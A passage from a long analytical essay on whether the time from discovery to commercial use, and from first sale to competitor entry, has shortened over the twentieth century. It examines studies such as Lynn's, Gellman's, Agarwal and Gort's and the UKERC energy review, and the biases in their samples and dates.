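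Development times, by contrast, could be biased if Lynn grouped innovations by the start of development, because slow recent projects could be missing from the last period. The 1950 cut-off gave each project about 15 years to reach the market before the commission reported, which is reasonable but incomplete protection against this truncation. If development times followed an exponential distribution with a constant mean of seven years, projects that began in 1950 and reached the market by 1965 would average five years, so truncation alone could produce the whole reported fall from seven to five. Real development times probably vary less, because hardly any project finishes immediately, and the bias would then be smaller.

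Hindsight also affects the choice of cases. Lynn studied "major" innovations, so one whose development started in 1948 had to become major by the mid-1960s to be included, while one from 1900 could have taken half a century. The last group is therefore biased towards innovations that developed quickly, though we can infer little from this about how much time passed between discovery and the start of development.

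### Consumer goods and government money

A change in the mix of innovations could also lower the averages. Suppose consumer innovations always took 20 years and industrial ones always took 34. If every innovation in the first period was industrial and every one in the last was for consumers, the average would fall by 14 years. A change in market type alone could therefore explain at most 14 of the 23 years, leaving at least nine unexplained.

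A shift this extreme was possible with this sample. The averages for the two types match the overall mean if about 12 of the 20 were consumer innovations and 8 were industrial, which is enough of each to fill the last period with one type and the first with the other. A partial shift seems more likely, and it would explain correspondingly less.

Funding could have had a similar effect. Privately funded innovations took 31 years and federally funded ones 19, so a complete change from private to federal money could explain at most 12 years. The federal share of funding almost certainly rose. Mansfield, Mettler and Packard (1980), in *Technology and Productivity in the United States*, reproduce official figures in which the government paid for just over half of American research and development in 1953, and its share before 1919 was surely far smaller. Market type and funding together might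 explain more than either does alone, but their contributions can't be added, because the same innovation could be both industrial and privately funded, and the commission's table doesn't show how the two overlap.

Lynn found that development took the same seven years with federal and private funding. This is some evidence against the idea that a shift towards federal funding really brought discoveries to market sooner, rather than only distorting the average. If the government had backed discoveries that private firms would have left alone for another decade, those discoveries would probably have needed longer development.

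Government projects may also have earlier recorded starts. The 1948 Air Force contract for numerically controlled machine tools set a clear date for the funding commitment, before anyone had built a prototype. A private firm's engineers might have done the same feasibility work without a separate contract, and a historian could easily count those years as incubation. Some of the 12-year gap between private and federal projects may therefore come from differences in how their starts were recorded.

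### Mansfield's evidence and the commission's caution

The commission also had a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, later the lead author of the 1980 chapter. He examined 12 innovations in four industries, among them the diesel locomotive, the continuous wide-strip steel mill and the high-speed bottle filler. The lag from invention to commercial introduction averaged about 14 years. It then took 1 to 15 more years for half the firms in an industry to adopt the innovation.

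A single average can't show whether lags were shrinking. Mansfield's evidence of change concerned diffusion, where he found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than in the past. Lynn found considerable acceleration between the early part of the century and the interwar years, but only a little more after 1945. Both studies therefore give at best weak support to the idea that innovations spread much faster in the 1950s than in the 1930s.

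The commission thought Mansfield's time estimates were "not very different from Lynn's", but his 14 years matches only Lynn's postwar total. Mansfield's chart of adoption goes back to 1890, so Lynn's mean for all twenty innovations, 26 years, is a fairer comparison. Because Mansfield's examples were mostly industrial equipment, one could even use Lynn's industrial mean of 34 years. The estimates probably differ because Mansfield counted from invention and Lynn from an earlier discovery.

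The commission was more cautious than its statement that every step was accelerating might suggest. It endorsed none of the studies it published, called Lynn's sample limited and warned that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive". It also doubted sweeping claims about the speed of scientific and technological progress. It concluded broadly that the pace had increased in recent decades and might increase further, without a sharp break in the next ten years.

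That conclusion rested partly on productivity. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. The commission considered Lynn's finding of a shrinking time scale "quite consistent" with these figures. But outside agriculture, growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%.

Mansfield and colleagues report that growth in output per hour then slowed, from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1966 to 2.3% between 1966 and 1973 and 1.0% between 1973 and 1977. Productivity is probably poor evidence about lags in either direction. Economists attributed the slowdown partly to lower investment, new regulation and changes in the workforce, which need not alter the time from invention to first sale. If faster growth did support the case for shorter lags, the slowdown would count against it.

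### The forecast for the next decade

The commission wrote that a major discovery may take as long as 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. It therefore thought it safe to conclude that most discoveries that would matter economically in the next decade were already in "a readily identifiable stage of commercial development".

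The arithmetic works for an average case. A discovery that took 19 years to have a large effect, and had it by 1976, would date from 1957 or earlier. By Lynn's postwar figures, its commercial development would take five of those years and its spread another five, so development would have to begin by 1966. However, an innovation that took three years to develop and three to spread could begin development in 1970 and still have a large effect by 1976.

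The phrase "as long as 14 years" presents an average as a maximum, which obscures a weakness in the forecast. The forecast depends on something closer to the minimum lag, because only unusually fast innovations could have upset it. The forecast also fits poorly with the finding that lags were shrinking. If discoveries were reaching the market ever sooner, the technologies of 1976 should have been harder to identify ten years ahead than those of 1966 had been.

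Several technologies fit the forecast well. By 1965 most American machine-tool manufacturers were exhibiting numerically controlled equipment, customers were receiving the first computers with integrated circuits, and colour television had become an important part of broadcasting. All three spread much further over the next decade.

The CT scanner is a fairly clear exception. Godfrey Hounsfield began work on it at the British company EMI in 1967, and hospitals were buying scanners within about six years. The microprocessor, which Intel put on sale in 1971, is harder to classify because it could be considered either a new invention, which would count against the forecast, or an improvement to the integrated circuit, which would support it. Most of its economic effect came after 1976 anyway. Since the commission claimed only that "most" of the important discoveries were already in development,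 a few exceptions do not refute its forecast.

An observer in 1966 would have had to separate numerical control and integrated circuits from technologies that looked just as promising and came to little, so they may have been less "readily identifiable" then than they are in hindsight. In the same month as the commission's report, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966) appraised emerging technologies and projected their effects over the next five to ten years. Checking such a list against later outcomes would be a fairer test than citing a few remembered successes, provided that the test also counts the technologies that disappointed and the important ones missing from the list.

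## Other government studies of the 1960s and 1970s

One later official study compared lags within the postwar decades, though none repeated Lynn's comparison across the century. Gellman Research Associates completed *Indicators of International Trends in Technological Innovation* for the US National Science Foundation in 1975. An international panel of experts picked 500 innovations that firms in leading industrial countries had introduced between 1953 and 1973. The panel chose them for their technological importance and their economic and social impact. They ranged from the integrated circuit and the laser to double-knit fabrics, and American industry produced 319 of them.

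Gellman's interval runs from the "first conception" of an innovation to its "first realization" on the market. The National Science Board, which governs the foundation and published the averages, described the starting point both as the first conception of the innovation and as the point where somebody established that the idea was technically feasible. Feasibility is close to a working demonstration, but conception may come years earlier, so Gellman's figures probably overstate the innovation lag somewhat.

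### Three periods of American manufacturing

For 277 innovations from American manufacturers, the mean lag from invention to commercial introduction was 7.8 years for those introduced in 1953–59, 6.9 years for 1960–66 and 7.2 years for 1967–73. Individual lags ranged from under a year to 82 years.

These differences are too small to mean much. The periods average about 92 innovations each, so moving the 82-year case from one period to another would change both means by about 0.8 years. That is more than the fall from the first period to the last. If lags followed an exponential distribution, the difference between two of these means would have a standard error of about one year. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because an exponential distribution with a mean near seven years would almost never produce a lag of 82 years.

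The rise of 0.3 years after 1966 is too small to need an explanation, though some observers blamed federal regulators for it. Regulation may well have delayed particular products, such as drugs.

Gellman grouped innovations by year of introduction, so right truncation can't have shortened the recent lags. Growth in the number of inventions could have shortened them a little. The Second World War may have lengthened the lags of the first period by delaying the introduction of some inventions of the late 1930s and 1940s until the 1950s. Both effects would make the later lags look shorter by comparison, yet the average lag barely fell.

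The mix of industries changed too. The National Science Board sorted manufacturing industries into three groups by their spending on research and development. In every period, the most research-intensive group (chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment, aircraft and instruments) had the shortest mean lag, and the least research-intensive group had the longest. The most research-intensive group produced 57% of the innovations in 1953–60, 74% in 1961–68 and 66% in 1969–73.

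So the average lag was lowest at about the time the fastest industries had their largest share. If the other industries had always taken five years longer than the fastest ones, the change in mix alone would have lowered the average by about 0.8 years and then raised it by 0.4, which is close to what Gellman found. The real gap may have been smaller, but there is little sign that any type of manufacturer was getting faster.

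The innovations also became less radical. By the firms' own ratings, "radical breakthroughs" fell from 35% of the rated innovations of 1953–59 to 18% of those of 1967–73. Breakthroughs probably take longer to reach the market than improvements do, so this change should have shortened the average lag as well.

### Did Lynn's trend continue?

Gellman's series starts too late to check Lynn's main result, the long decline between the early twentieth century and the years after 1945. It can only help show whether the decline continued.

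Lynn's total fell from 24 years in 1920–44 to 14 in 1945–64, or about 2.4% a year between the midpoints of those periods. At the same rate, Gellman's mean would have fallen from 7.8 years in 1953–59 to 5.6 in 1967–73. The actual mean was 7.2, about one and a half standard errors higher, which is weak evidence against a continued fall at Lynn's pace. The comparison is also imperfect because most of Lynn's fall came in the incubation period, much of which may lie before the first conception of a product.

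The drop from Lynn's last figure, 14 years, to Gellman's 7 comes mostly from Gellman's later starting point. Lynn had counted from basic discovery, but when the National Science Board published Gellman's averages, it also printed Lynn's totals of 37, 24 and 14 years as times between "invention and innovation". The board warned that such intervals were usually not comparable from one study to another. A reader who missed the warning could treat 37, 24, 14 and 7 as one series and conclude that lags had halved every couple of decades.

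### Five countries

Gellman's international comparison uses two periods instead of three and includes innovations from outside manufacturing. It groups them by year of introduction and gives these means, in years:

| Country | 1953–62 | 1963–73 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.4 | 6.4 | −2.0 |
| France | 7.5 | 7.3 | −0.2 |
| West Germany | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.1 |
| United Kingdom | 5.1 | 7.5 | +2.4 |
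| Japan | too few cases | 3.6 | unknown |

Only the American lag fell substantially. The British lag rose by more than the American one fell, and the French and West German lags stayed level. A general force such as faster communication or better-organised research should have shortened lags in Europe too. But the European samples are small. The four countries other than the United States supplied 173 innovations between them, and one supplied only 21, so a few products that were slow to reach the market could explain the British rise.

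The two-year fall in the average American lag is the best evidence in these studies that lags shrank. With roughly 160 innovations in each period, the fall has a standard error of about 0.8 years if lags are exponentially distributed, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large.

This drop is hard to reconcile with the manufacturing figures, though. If manufacturers' innovations and lags were spread evenly within each of the shorter periods, their mean lag would have dropped by only about half a year between 1953–62 and 1963–73. To account for the rest, the mean lag of the 42 innovations that appear only in the international comparison would have had to fall from about 14 years to about two, by a rough calculation, which seems unlikely. A more plausible explanation is that the early 1960s contained several products that were very slow to reach the market. These raise the first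 average when the dividing line falls at the end of 1962, but are averaged into the middle group when there are three periods. The trend is weak because it depends so much on where the periods are divided.

The National Science Board's next report in the series, *Science Indicators 1976* (1977), used Gellman's innovations again to study company size and how radical each product was, but its index lists no tables on the lag. In the introduction, the board explains that it had dropped a few indicators after reviewing their usefulness, statistical significance and reliability. It doesn't name them, though the lag would have been a reasonable one to drop.

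### Weapons, basic research and the choice of starting point

Two studies from the 1960s are famous for reaching different conclusions about the value of basic research. They are less useful for measuring lags, because each study's research question determined how far back it went.

The US Department of Defense started Project Hindsight to find out whether its spending on research had paid off. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, and identified about 700 pieces of research and development that had made them better than their predecessors. They classed 91% of these as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% came from science not directed towards a practical need.

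The teams looked back about 20 years, to the end of the Second World War, which was sensible for judging the department's recent spending. But no contribution could then be much more than 20 years old, so any average lag from these data would be short partly because of the cut-off. The study excluded the physics of the 1920s and 1930s, without which nobody could have designed a transistor or a nuclear warhead. Hindsight also traced research to its use in military equipment, which has a single buyer who often pays for the development, so its timing is weak evidence of how long products take to reach a market.

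The National Science Foundation had reason to dislike Hindsight's result, and it paid the Illinois Institute of Technology for a study that looked much further back. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, known as TRACES, appeared in December 1968. It covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. The researchers identified 341 key events, some of them more than 50 years before the innovation, and attributed about 70% to research with no practical mission. Sixteen years later, *Technological Innovation in the '80s* (Coles, 1984) included a diagram adapted from the study's history of the electron microscope.

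TRACES shows how much the measured interval depends on the starting point. In the same five cases, research without a practical mission was most intense 20 to 30 years before the innovation, while the time from the conception of the innovation to its demonstration averaged only nine years. The longer interval supports the argument that innovation depends on patient support for science, but the time a new product takes is closer to the shorter one, plus any time between demonstration and first sale.

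Both studies traced innovations to their scientific roots, which is a fair way to find out what the innovations depended on. But every discovery rests on earlier ones, so the search has no natural end, and the measured lag depends mostly on how far back the researchers looked. If researchers traced old innovations further back than recent ones, the lag could appear to have shortened even if it had not.

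No breakdown of lags by period seems to exist for either study. With five cases, TRACES could not have supported one.

### The Battelle cases

In 1973 Battelle's laboratories in Columbus, Ohio, followed up TRACES with *Interactions of Science and Technology in the Innovative Process*, again for the National Science Foundation. It was another set of case histories, several of them on innovations already covered in TRACES. Klein used nine of its developments, which took a mean of 18 years, ranging from six for the video tape recorder (1950–56) to 32 for the heart pacemaker (1928–60).

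Gellman defined its two dates in almost the same words as Battelle but got a mean of about seven years, less than half of Battelle's. The difference probably comes from which cases each study chose. Battelle looked for innovations with a rich scientific history, and its researchers reconstructed that history in detail. Gellman's panel covered industry much more broadly, and firms rated 41% of the American innovations as improvements to existing technology. Gellman's information on the sources of each innovation also left out any research done before its conception.

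Battelle did not set out to test whether lags had changed. Klein later compared the three most recent cases with all nine and found that the recent ones were slightly slower on average, but that result depends heavily on the pacemaker. Without it, the other two recent cases average 12.5 years, compared with 16.5 for all eight remaining cases. Two or three recent cases are weak evidence for or against a fall in lags.

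### The OECD review

In March 1968, science ministers from the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, asked for a report on what makes innovation succeed. Keith Pavitt wrote the OECD's report, *The Conditions for Success in Technological Innovation*, with help from Salomon Wald, and it appeared in 1971. It drew on about ten years of empirical research, so it might have settled what studies of single samples could not.

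Pavitt counted the idea itself as the invention. He called the distinction between invention and innovation partly artificial because people keep inventing throughout the life of a technology. Improving a production method, for instance, may require new inventions long after the product goes on sale.

The review's main conclusions concern the roles of large and small firms, the size of national markets, management, universities and government policy. They do not include a shortening of lags. This is only mild evidence against Lynn, since the ministers had asked about success rather than speed. Still, a general acceleration would have mattered a great deal to governments deciding how to support research, and Lynn's figures had been public for five years.

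According to the OECD review, four empirical studies found that between two thirds and three quarters of innovations began with a clear market need. The rest began with a technical opportunity, and a larger share of them were radical. When an innovation began with a need, a lag measured from basic discovery includes years in which nobody was trying to make the product. Those years are useful for studying how scientific discoveries come to be applied, but they are a poor guide to how long a firm will take once it knows what it wants to make.

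Of the four American studies, only Gellman's compared lags between periods. Project Hindsight, TRACES and Battelle traced where innovations came from, and Klein, not Battelle, compared the Battelle cases over time. The OECD review did not test for a trend either. By the mid-1970s, the long decline in lags that Lynn reported still rested on his own twenty cases. The one official series that might have extended it showed a steady lag of about seven years among American manufacturers.

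## How soon competitors entered new product markets, 1887 to 1986

Agarwal and Gort found a steeper fall than Lynn did, but they measured a different interval. Their competitor-entry interval runs from the first firm's commercial introduction of a product until later competitors begin to enter the market. For 46 major product innovations in the United States, the mean interval fell by about 90 percent, from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86.

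This interval starts when the innovation lag ends, so the result says nothing directly about whether new products reached the market sooner.

### Gort and Klepper's product histories

The method comes from *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations* (Gort and Klepper, 1982), which traced the number of firms making each of 46 new products. Gort and Konakayama (1978) used six of these histories in *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*. Their counts of firms came from the Thomas Register of American Manufacturers, a trade directory, with help from industry experts and other trade sources.

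Gort and Klepper divided each product's history into five stages. In stage 1, the original producers face few or no competitors. Many firms enter in stage 2, and the number of firms levels off in stage 3. In stage 4 more firms leave than enter, and in stage 5 the market is mature. The competitor-entry interval corresponds to stage 1.

Both studies cover 46 products, but their lists can't be identical, because Gort and Klepper's records stopped in 1973, too early for many innovations of 1967–86. *Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998) gives some idea of how the list changed. Agarwal took 31 of her 33 products from Gort and Klepper's pool and added contact lenses and the video cassette recorder. She left out the other 15, including nylon and computers, whose directory listings had gaps or had changed in meaning, and DDT, which had been discontinued. If the 2001 study built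 on her list, it overlaps heavily with the 1982 one, and the two are not independent evidence of a trend.

### When entry "begins"

Gort and Konakayama describe stage 1 as the time when the original producers have no competitors, but they end it at the "take-off" in net entry (firms entering minus firms leaving). The first rival may appear well before then. In *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, Agarwal and Gort (1996) counted 331 firms that entered 25 new markets during stage 1, or about 13 per market including the pioneers, so many of these markets had some competition before the take-off. Stage 1 lasted 9.8 years on average, with a median of seven.

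The 2001 study probably uses the same boundary. If so, a market that drew one rival after five years and many after 33 has an interval of 33 years. The fall to 3.4 years would then show that many competitors entered sooner, but the pioneer's time alone in the market may have changed much less.

Wars can lengthen the interval too. Television sets went on sale in 1939, and Gort and Konakayama's period of rapid entry begins in 1946. For much of the time between, the US government barred American firms from making sets for civilians. The war shortened the interval for penicillin, because the government recruited 21 companies to make it before it reached pharmacies.

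### Why competitors might arrive sooner or later

Agarwal and Gort considered reasons for the interval to lengthen as well as to shorten. They attribute the fall largely to a decline in the pioneer's absolute cost advantage (its ability to make the product more cheaply than a newcomer at any scale of production) and partly to the growth of markets.

Suppose a pioneer makes a pump for $60 and sells it for $90. A newcomer without the pioneer's experience would spend $100 per pump and lose $10 on each sale. If it could cut its cost to $80 by hiring two of the pioneer's engineers, it could enter the market at a profit. Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study had already suggested that such knowledge spreads as a market develops. Trade journals appear and experienced technicians and managers become available for hire, so a firm depends less on what it has learned from its own production.

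Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, add research publications, plant tours and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) to the ways competitors learn about new products. They cite a study by Mansfield which found that detailed knowledge of new products and processes leaked out within about a year of introduction. Another of his studies found that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's costs.

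Gort and Konakayama's model of six products, including transistors and television sets, offers some support for the role of experience. Entry slowed as existing firms accumulated output, which Gort and Konakayama used as a measure of the firms' experience and goodwill. Entry rose with the number of firms already in the market, apparently because their success made it look less risky. But the model covers the years after the take-off, and Gort and Konakayama thought that public policy and other institutions might matter more in stage 1.

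Larger markets could bring competitors in sooner even if they learned no faster. Suppose entry is worthwhile once a product's annual sales reach $8 million, and sales grow by 10% a year. A product with initial annual sales of $1 million would take about 22 years to reach that level. In a larger economy, the same product might start at $5 million and take about five years.

For most of the century an American patent lasted 17 years, so a pioneer would have needed a series of patents or some other protection to keep rivals out for 33 years. Patents could have lengthened the interval if firms had become better at using them, but an interval of 3.4 years is far shorter than a patent's term, which suggests that recent competitors could often license or design around patents. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research in which patents protected innovators in fewer industries than lead time and production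 experience did.

Rising capital needs would also tend to delay competitors. Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study cites work on 46 food manufacturing industries, where high capital commitments reduced both entry and exit. If a product is more useful when many people own it, a newcomer may also be delayed by having to persuade buyers to leave the system everyone else uses. Lieberman and Montgomery think such network effects grew more important as the information economy expanded. The average interval still fell, so any such delays were too weak to offset the forces bringing competitors in sooner.

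The contribution of each force is harder to estimate. Skilled staff became easier to hire as markets grew, and with only 46 products spread over a century, the two effects are hard to separate. The best test would compare products introduced in the same period. If market size was the main cause, rivals should have entered large markets much sooner than small ones. If knowledge was the main cause, they should have entered soonest where they could hire experienced people or learn from the product itself, even in small markets.

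### How the innovation lag can lengthen while rivals get faster

Consider two generations of a hypothetical medical pump:

| Event or interval | Early pump | Later pump |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1900 | 1950 |
| First sale | 1905 | 1968 |
| Start of entry by competitors | 1935 | 1971 |
| Innovation lag | 5 years | 18 years |
| Competitor-entry interval | 30 years | 3 years |
| Invention to competition | 35 years | 21 years |

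The innovation lag rises by 13 years, so buyers wait much longer for the first pump. The competitor-entry interval falls by 27 years, which shortens the total time from invention to competition. Someone who looked only at the last two rows would wrongly conclude that innovation had sped up.

A longer delay between invention and first sale might even shorten the time before competitors entered. If safety testing kept the later pump off the market for ten years, rivals would have had ten more years to read about it, hire people who had worked on it and develop their own versions. They could then enter soon after the first sale.

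The personal computer took years to reach the market, but the first competitor entered in the same year as the pioneer. According to Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), people conceived of the product in the 1950s and it became technically possible in the 1960s. The first commercial machines, the Mark-8 and the MCM-70, both appeared in 1974, about five to 14 years after the product became technically possible. The Altair 8800 followed in 1975.

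Faster entry by rivals could also shorten or lengthen the innovation lag. A firm that expects only three years without competition may hurry its product to market, or it may decide that three years of profit can't repay the cost of development and leave the invention unused.

### Could the sample have produced the fall?

The last group may be missing products that were slow to attract competitors. Grouping by year of introduction protected Gellman's averages from this right truncation because those intervals ended at introduction, but competitor-entry intervals start at introduction and are still exposed to it.

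The records for Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study and for Agarwal's 1998 study ended in 1991. Suppose the 2001 study's records also ended then, that it left out products that had not yet attracted competitors, and that introductions were spread evenly over 1967–86. If the intervals were exponentially distributed and their true mean had stayed at 33 years, the mean for products that had attracted competitors by 1991 would be 7.4 years. Ending the records in 1991 could therefore make the interval appear to fall sharply even if it had not changed, but not all the way to 3.4 years. A constant mean of 33 years would also imply that about two thirds of the major products introduced in 1967–86 had still not seen an influx of competitors by 1991, which is hard to believe because the products of that period included the pocket calculator, the video cassette recorder and the personal computer.

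Under the same assumptions, a true mean of four years would appear as 3.4. The correction is small because most products would have attracted competitors before the records ended. But the result depends on when the products were introduced. If most of the last group dated from around 1984, those products could not have shown an interval longer than about seven years, and an average of 3.4 would be weak evidence of the true mean.

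The number of products in each group therefore matters. With 46 products over a century, a 20-year period would have about nine on average, but the spread may be very uneven. Agarwal's 1998 list gives some idea of how uneven. Sorted into 20-year periods by year of introduction, her 33 products look like this:

| Introduced | Products | High-technology products |
|---|---|---|
| 1907–26 | 5 | 3 |
| 1927–46 | 15 | 8 |
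| 1947–66 | 12 | 9 |
| 1967–86 | 1 | 1 |

The last row contains only the video cassette recorder, and nothing on the list dates from before 1908, so the 2001 study must have added products at both ends or changed some of the dates. The two averages that define the study's trend come from the periods where her list has the fewest cases.

Chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. If intervals were exponentially distributed with the same true mean in both periods, the means of two groups of five products would differ tenfold or more in fewer than one in 500 samples. The exact size of the fall is much less certain. In an early group of five with a mean of 33 years, removing one product with an interval of 80 years would lower the mean to about 21.

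High-technology products rose from three of the five in 1907–26 to nine of the 12 in 1947–66. This might have shortened the average, because outsiders seem to do well in technical markets. In the 1996 study, 80% of new entrants to technical markets survived for four years, compared with 71% in other markets. But if the 2001 sample changed in a similar way, the effect would have been modest. If high-technology products always took five years to attract competitors and other products always took 20, moving from 60% high technology to 75% would lower the average only from 11 years to 8.8.

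The high-technology label is also crude. Agarwal applied a classification published in 1991 to products from much earlier decades. The classification counts paints and outboard motors as high technology but contact lenses as low, and it doesn't measure how easy a product is to copy.

A shift towards government buyers may matter more. Five of the 12 products from 1947–66 were guided missiles, jet engines, nuclear reactors, radar antenna assemblies and rocket engines. The US government supported the development of all five and could bring in several manufacturers at once, so rapid entry into those markets would be weak evidence that competitors had become quicker at copying consumer goods.

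If a pioneer and its product disappeared before any competitor entered the market, there is no interval to measure. A list of major innovations will probably leave out such products in every period, so the figures of 33 and 3.4 years describe markets that succeeded.

### Introduction dates and market boundaries

Agarwal took her introduction dates from the Thomas Register, and some are clearly later than the first sale. She dates antibiotics to 1948, although American pharmacies were selling penicillin in 1945, and paints to 1934, although people have used paint since prehistoric times. A directory can show when it first listed a category of manufacturer, but that may be years after the product reached buyers. Similar errors in the 2001 study would distort the trend only if the delay in listing differed between early and late products.

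Lieberman and Montgomery identify a related bias. Sources may date a market from its first successful firm and omit earlier pioneers that failed, which makes the interval before competitors entered look too short. If historians forget old failures more often than recent ones, the early intervals are the most likely to be understated, and the true fall was larger than reported.

The result also depends on how broadly a market is defined. Lieberman and Montgomery object to a study that classed Xerox as a follower in copiers, because they consider Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Xerox's arrival helps end another firm's time alone in the market if all copiers count as one market, but starts a new interval if plain-paper copiers count as a separate one. A researcher who defined old markets broadly and new ones narrowly, or the reverse, could create an apparent trend in how soon competitors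 arrived.

The Thomas Register lists American manufacturers, so it could also miss competition from imported goods, which by the 1970s was important for products such as video cassette recorders. Such omissions would make recent intervals look longer than they were, so they can't explain why the measured intervals shortened.

### Later evidence on the trend

Lieberman and Montgomery accept that competitors now respond faster. They cite Agarwal and Gort, who found a long decline in the time competitors took to enter new markets, and Vakratsas and colleagues (2003), who found that followers entered more recent product categories faster. Faster entry did not completely remove the pioneer's advantage.

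Evidence on imitation also fits the recent end of the trend. In a 1981 study by Mansfield that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, competitors had duplicated 60% of patented innovations within four years of introduction. If imitation times follow an exponential distribution, their mean is about 4.4 years, close to Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 for 1967–86. The measures differ, because one competitor can duplicate a product without many others entering the market. Mansfield's figure also doesn't measure how long imitation took in 1900.

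Research on buyers supports the idea that market growth mattered. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) found that households adopted new products faster over time, but that rising purchasing power, demographic changes and a different mix of products explained nearly all the variation in speed, with no systematic trend remaining. Similar causes could explain some of the fall in the time before competitors entered, since firms have more reason to enter a market when customers are ready to buy.

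Faster entry may in turn have brought products into wide use sooner. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argue that the first versions of a new product are primitive and sell slowly, and that sales take off after new firms improve its quality. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, Agarwal and Bayus studied 30 innovations and found that competitors' entry mattered more to takeoff than falling prices. All 30 had led to successful new markets, however, so the sample can't show how often sales failed to take off after competitors entered. Firms may also enter because they expect sales to rise, which would make entry partly a result of the coming takeoff.

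Competition did not bring rapid growth in personal computer sales. Bayus and colleagues report that only a few thousand units sold in each year from 1974 to 1981, and date the sales take-off to 1982, eight years after the first two machines appeared.

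## Energy technologies from invention to wide sale

Studying a single field should show whether lags fell within one type of technology or only in the average across types. Energy is a good choice because climate policy has given researchers a reason to measure its lags carefully. UKERC's *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies* explains that some people want governments to spend less on deploying existing low-carbon technologies and more on inventing better ones. That makes sense only if the new technologies can spread soon enough to help limit climate change.

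The UK Energy Research Centre's 2015 review of 14 innovations found an average of 39 years from invention to widespread commercialisation, according to themindworks.me's *It takes long from invention to commercialization*. The researchers later cut the list to 13, changed their definition of widespread commercialisation and published the results in a journal.

### Thirteen technologies in order of invention

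In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), Gross, Hanna and colleagues generally dated an invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype, anywhere in the world. They dated market entry to the first commercial sale or, for power stations, to the first commercial unit to supply the grid. They dated wide use to when the number in use, or the installed capacity, first passed 20% of its peak. For most technologies, the dates of market entry and wide use come from a single early market, such as Denmark for wind power.

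The total time ranged from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. The median was 32 years, and the mean, calculated from the published dates, was 36.5. The median time was 18 years before market entry and 18 years after it.

| Technology | Type | Invention | Market entry | Wide use | Years before entry | Years after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | New product | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 | 46 |
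| Cathode-ray television | New product | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 | 18 |
| Nuclear power | Power generation | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 | 21 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | Power generation | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 41 | 5 |
| Solar panels | Power generation | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 18 |
| Video cassette recorder | New product | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 8 |
| Wind power | Power generation | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 | 18 |
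| Cash machine | New product | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 7 | 15 |
| Mobile phone | Replacement | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 16 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Replacement | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 5 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery | Replacement | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 15 |
| LCD television | Replacement | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 15 |
| LED light | Replacement | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | 10 | over 14 |

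The time from invention to market entry seems to have fallen steeply. It averages 26.6 years for the seven technologies invented by 1957 and 8.7 years for the six invented later. All of the older technologies took at least 18 years, while the newer ones took 13 at most. Gross and colleagues noticed that recent products had generally moved from invention to wide use faster, but thought that confirming a trend would require a larger sample, spread more evenly over time.

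Right truncation could account for part of the fall. The researchers chose technologies that had already succeeded, and only LED lights had yet to reach wide use. Solar panels took 55 years to go from invention to wide use. A technology invented in 1970 that took as long would have reached wide use in 2025, too late for the study.

Sorting by date of market entry gives a different answer, with the average wait rising from 17.1 years for the seven technologies that entered by 1981 to 19.7 for the six that entered later. But this result depends on the gas turbine, which entered the British market only after a European restriction on gas-fired generation (1975–1990) ended. The study's own averages seem to be calculated with the turbine's wait ending in 1975, which makes it 26 years instead of 41. With that date, the average falls from 20.1 years for the first seven entrants to 13.7 for the other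 six.

Some of the entry dates are also much later than the first sale. For the car, Gross and colleagues use the Ford Model T of 1908, although Karl Benz was selling cars by 1888. Large combined-cycle turbines were on sale in Japan and France in 1970. Barclays installed cash machines in London in 1967, four years before the study's entry date for them. Bell Laboratories used solar panels to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955, a year after it made the first silicon cell, but the study dates their entry from the first commercial supply to the German grid.

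Using the earliest commercial dates available for all 13 technologies lowers the average lag to about 15 years for the older seven and about seven years for the newer six. The lag then falls by eight years from the older group to the newer one, instead of 18. That is still a large fall, so late entry dates can't be the whole explanation.

### Power stations and consumer products

Power generation took longer to reach the market than the other technologies. The median time from invention to market entry was 24 years for the four generation technologies and 12 for the nine consumer and end-use products. The medians from market entry to wide sale were much closer, at 19 years and 15. Power stations last for decades, so utilities replace them slowly, and engineers need time to develop large units.

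An average that pools the two types could easily mislead. Counting 26 years for the gas turbine, the mean lag before entry is 25.8 years for power generation and 13.3 for everything else. If power generation fell from half of a sample to a tenth, the average would drop from 19.5 years to 14.6, even if the lag for each type stayed the same.

In this sample, however, removing the power stations hardly changes the trend. The three other technologies invented by 1957 (the car, the cathode-ray television and the video recorder) averaged 22.7 years before entry, still far longer than the later group's 8.7 years.

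The more important difference may be between new products and replacements for existing ones. A fluorescent bulb fits an existing socket, but a television needs broadcasters. All three of the early consumer products were new, while five of the six later technologies were replacements. Without early replacements for comparison, it is impossible to know whether the later products were faster because of their period or their type.

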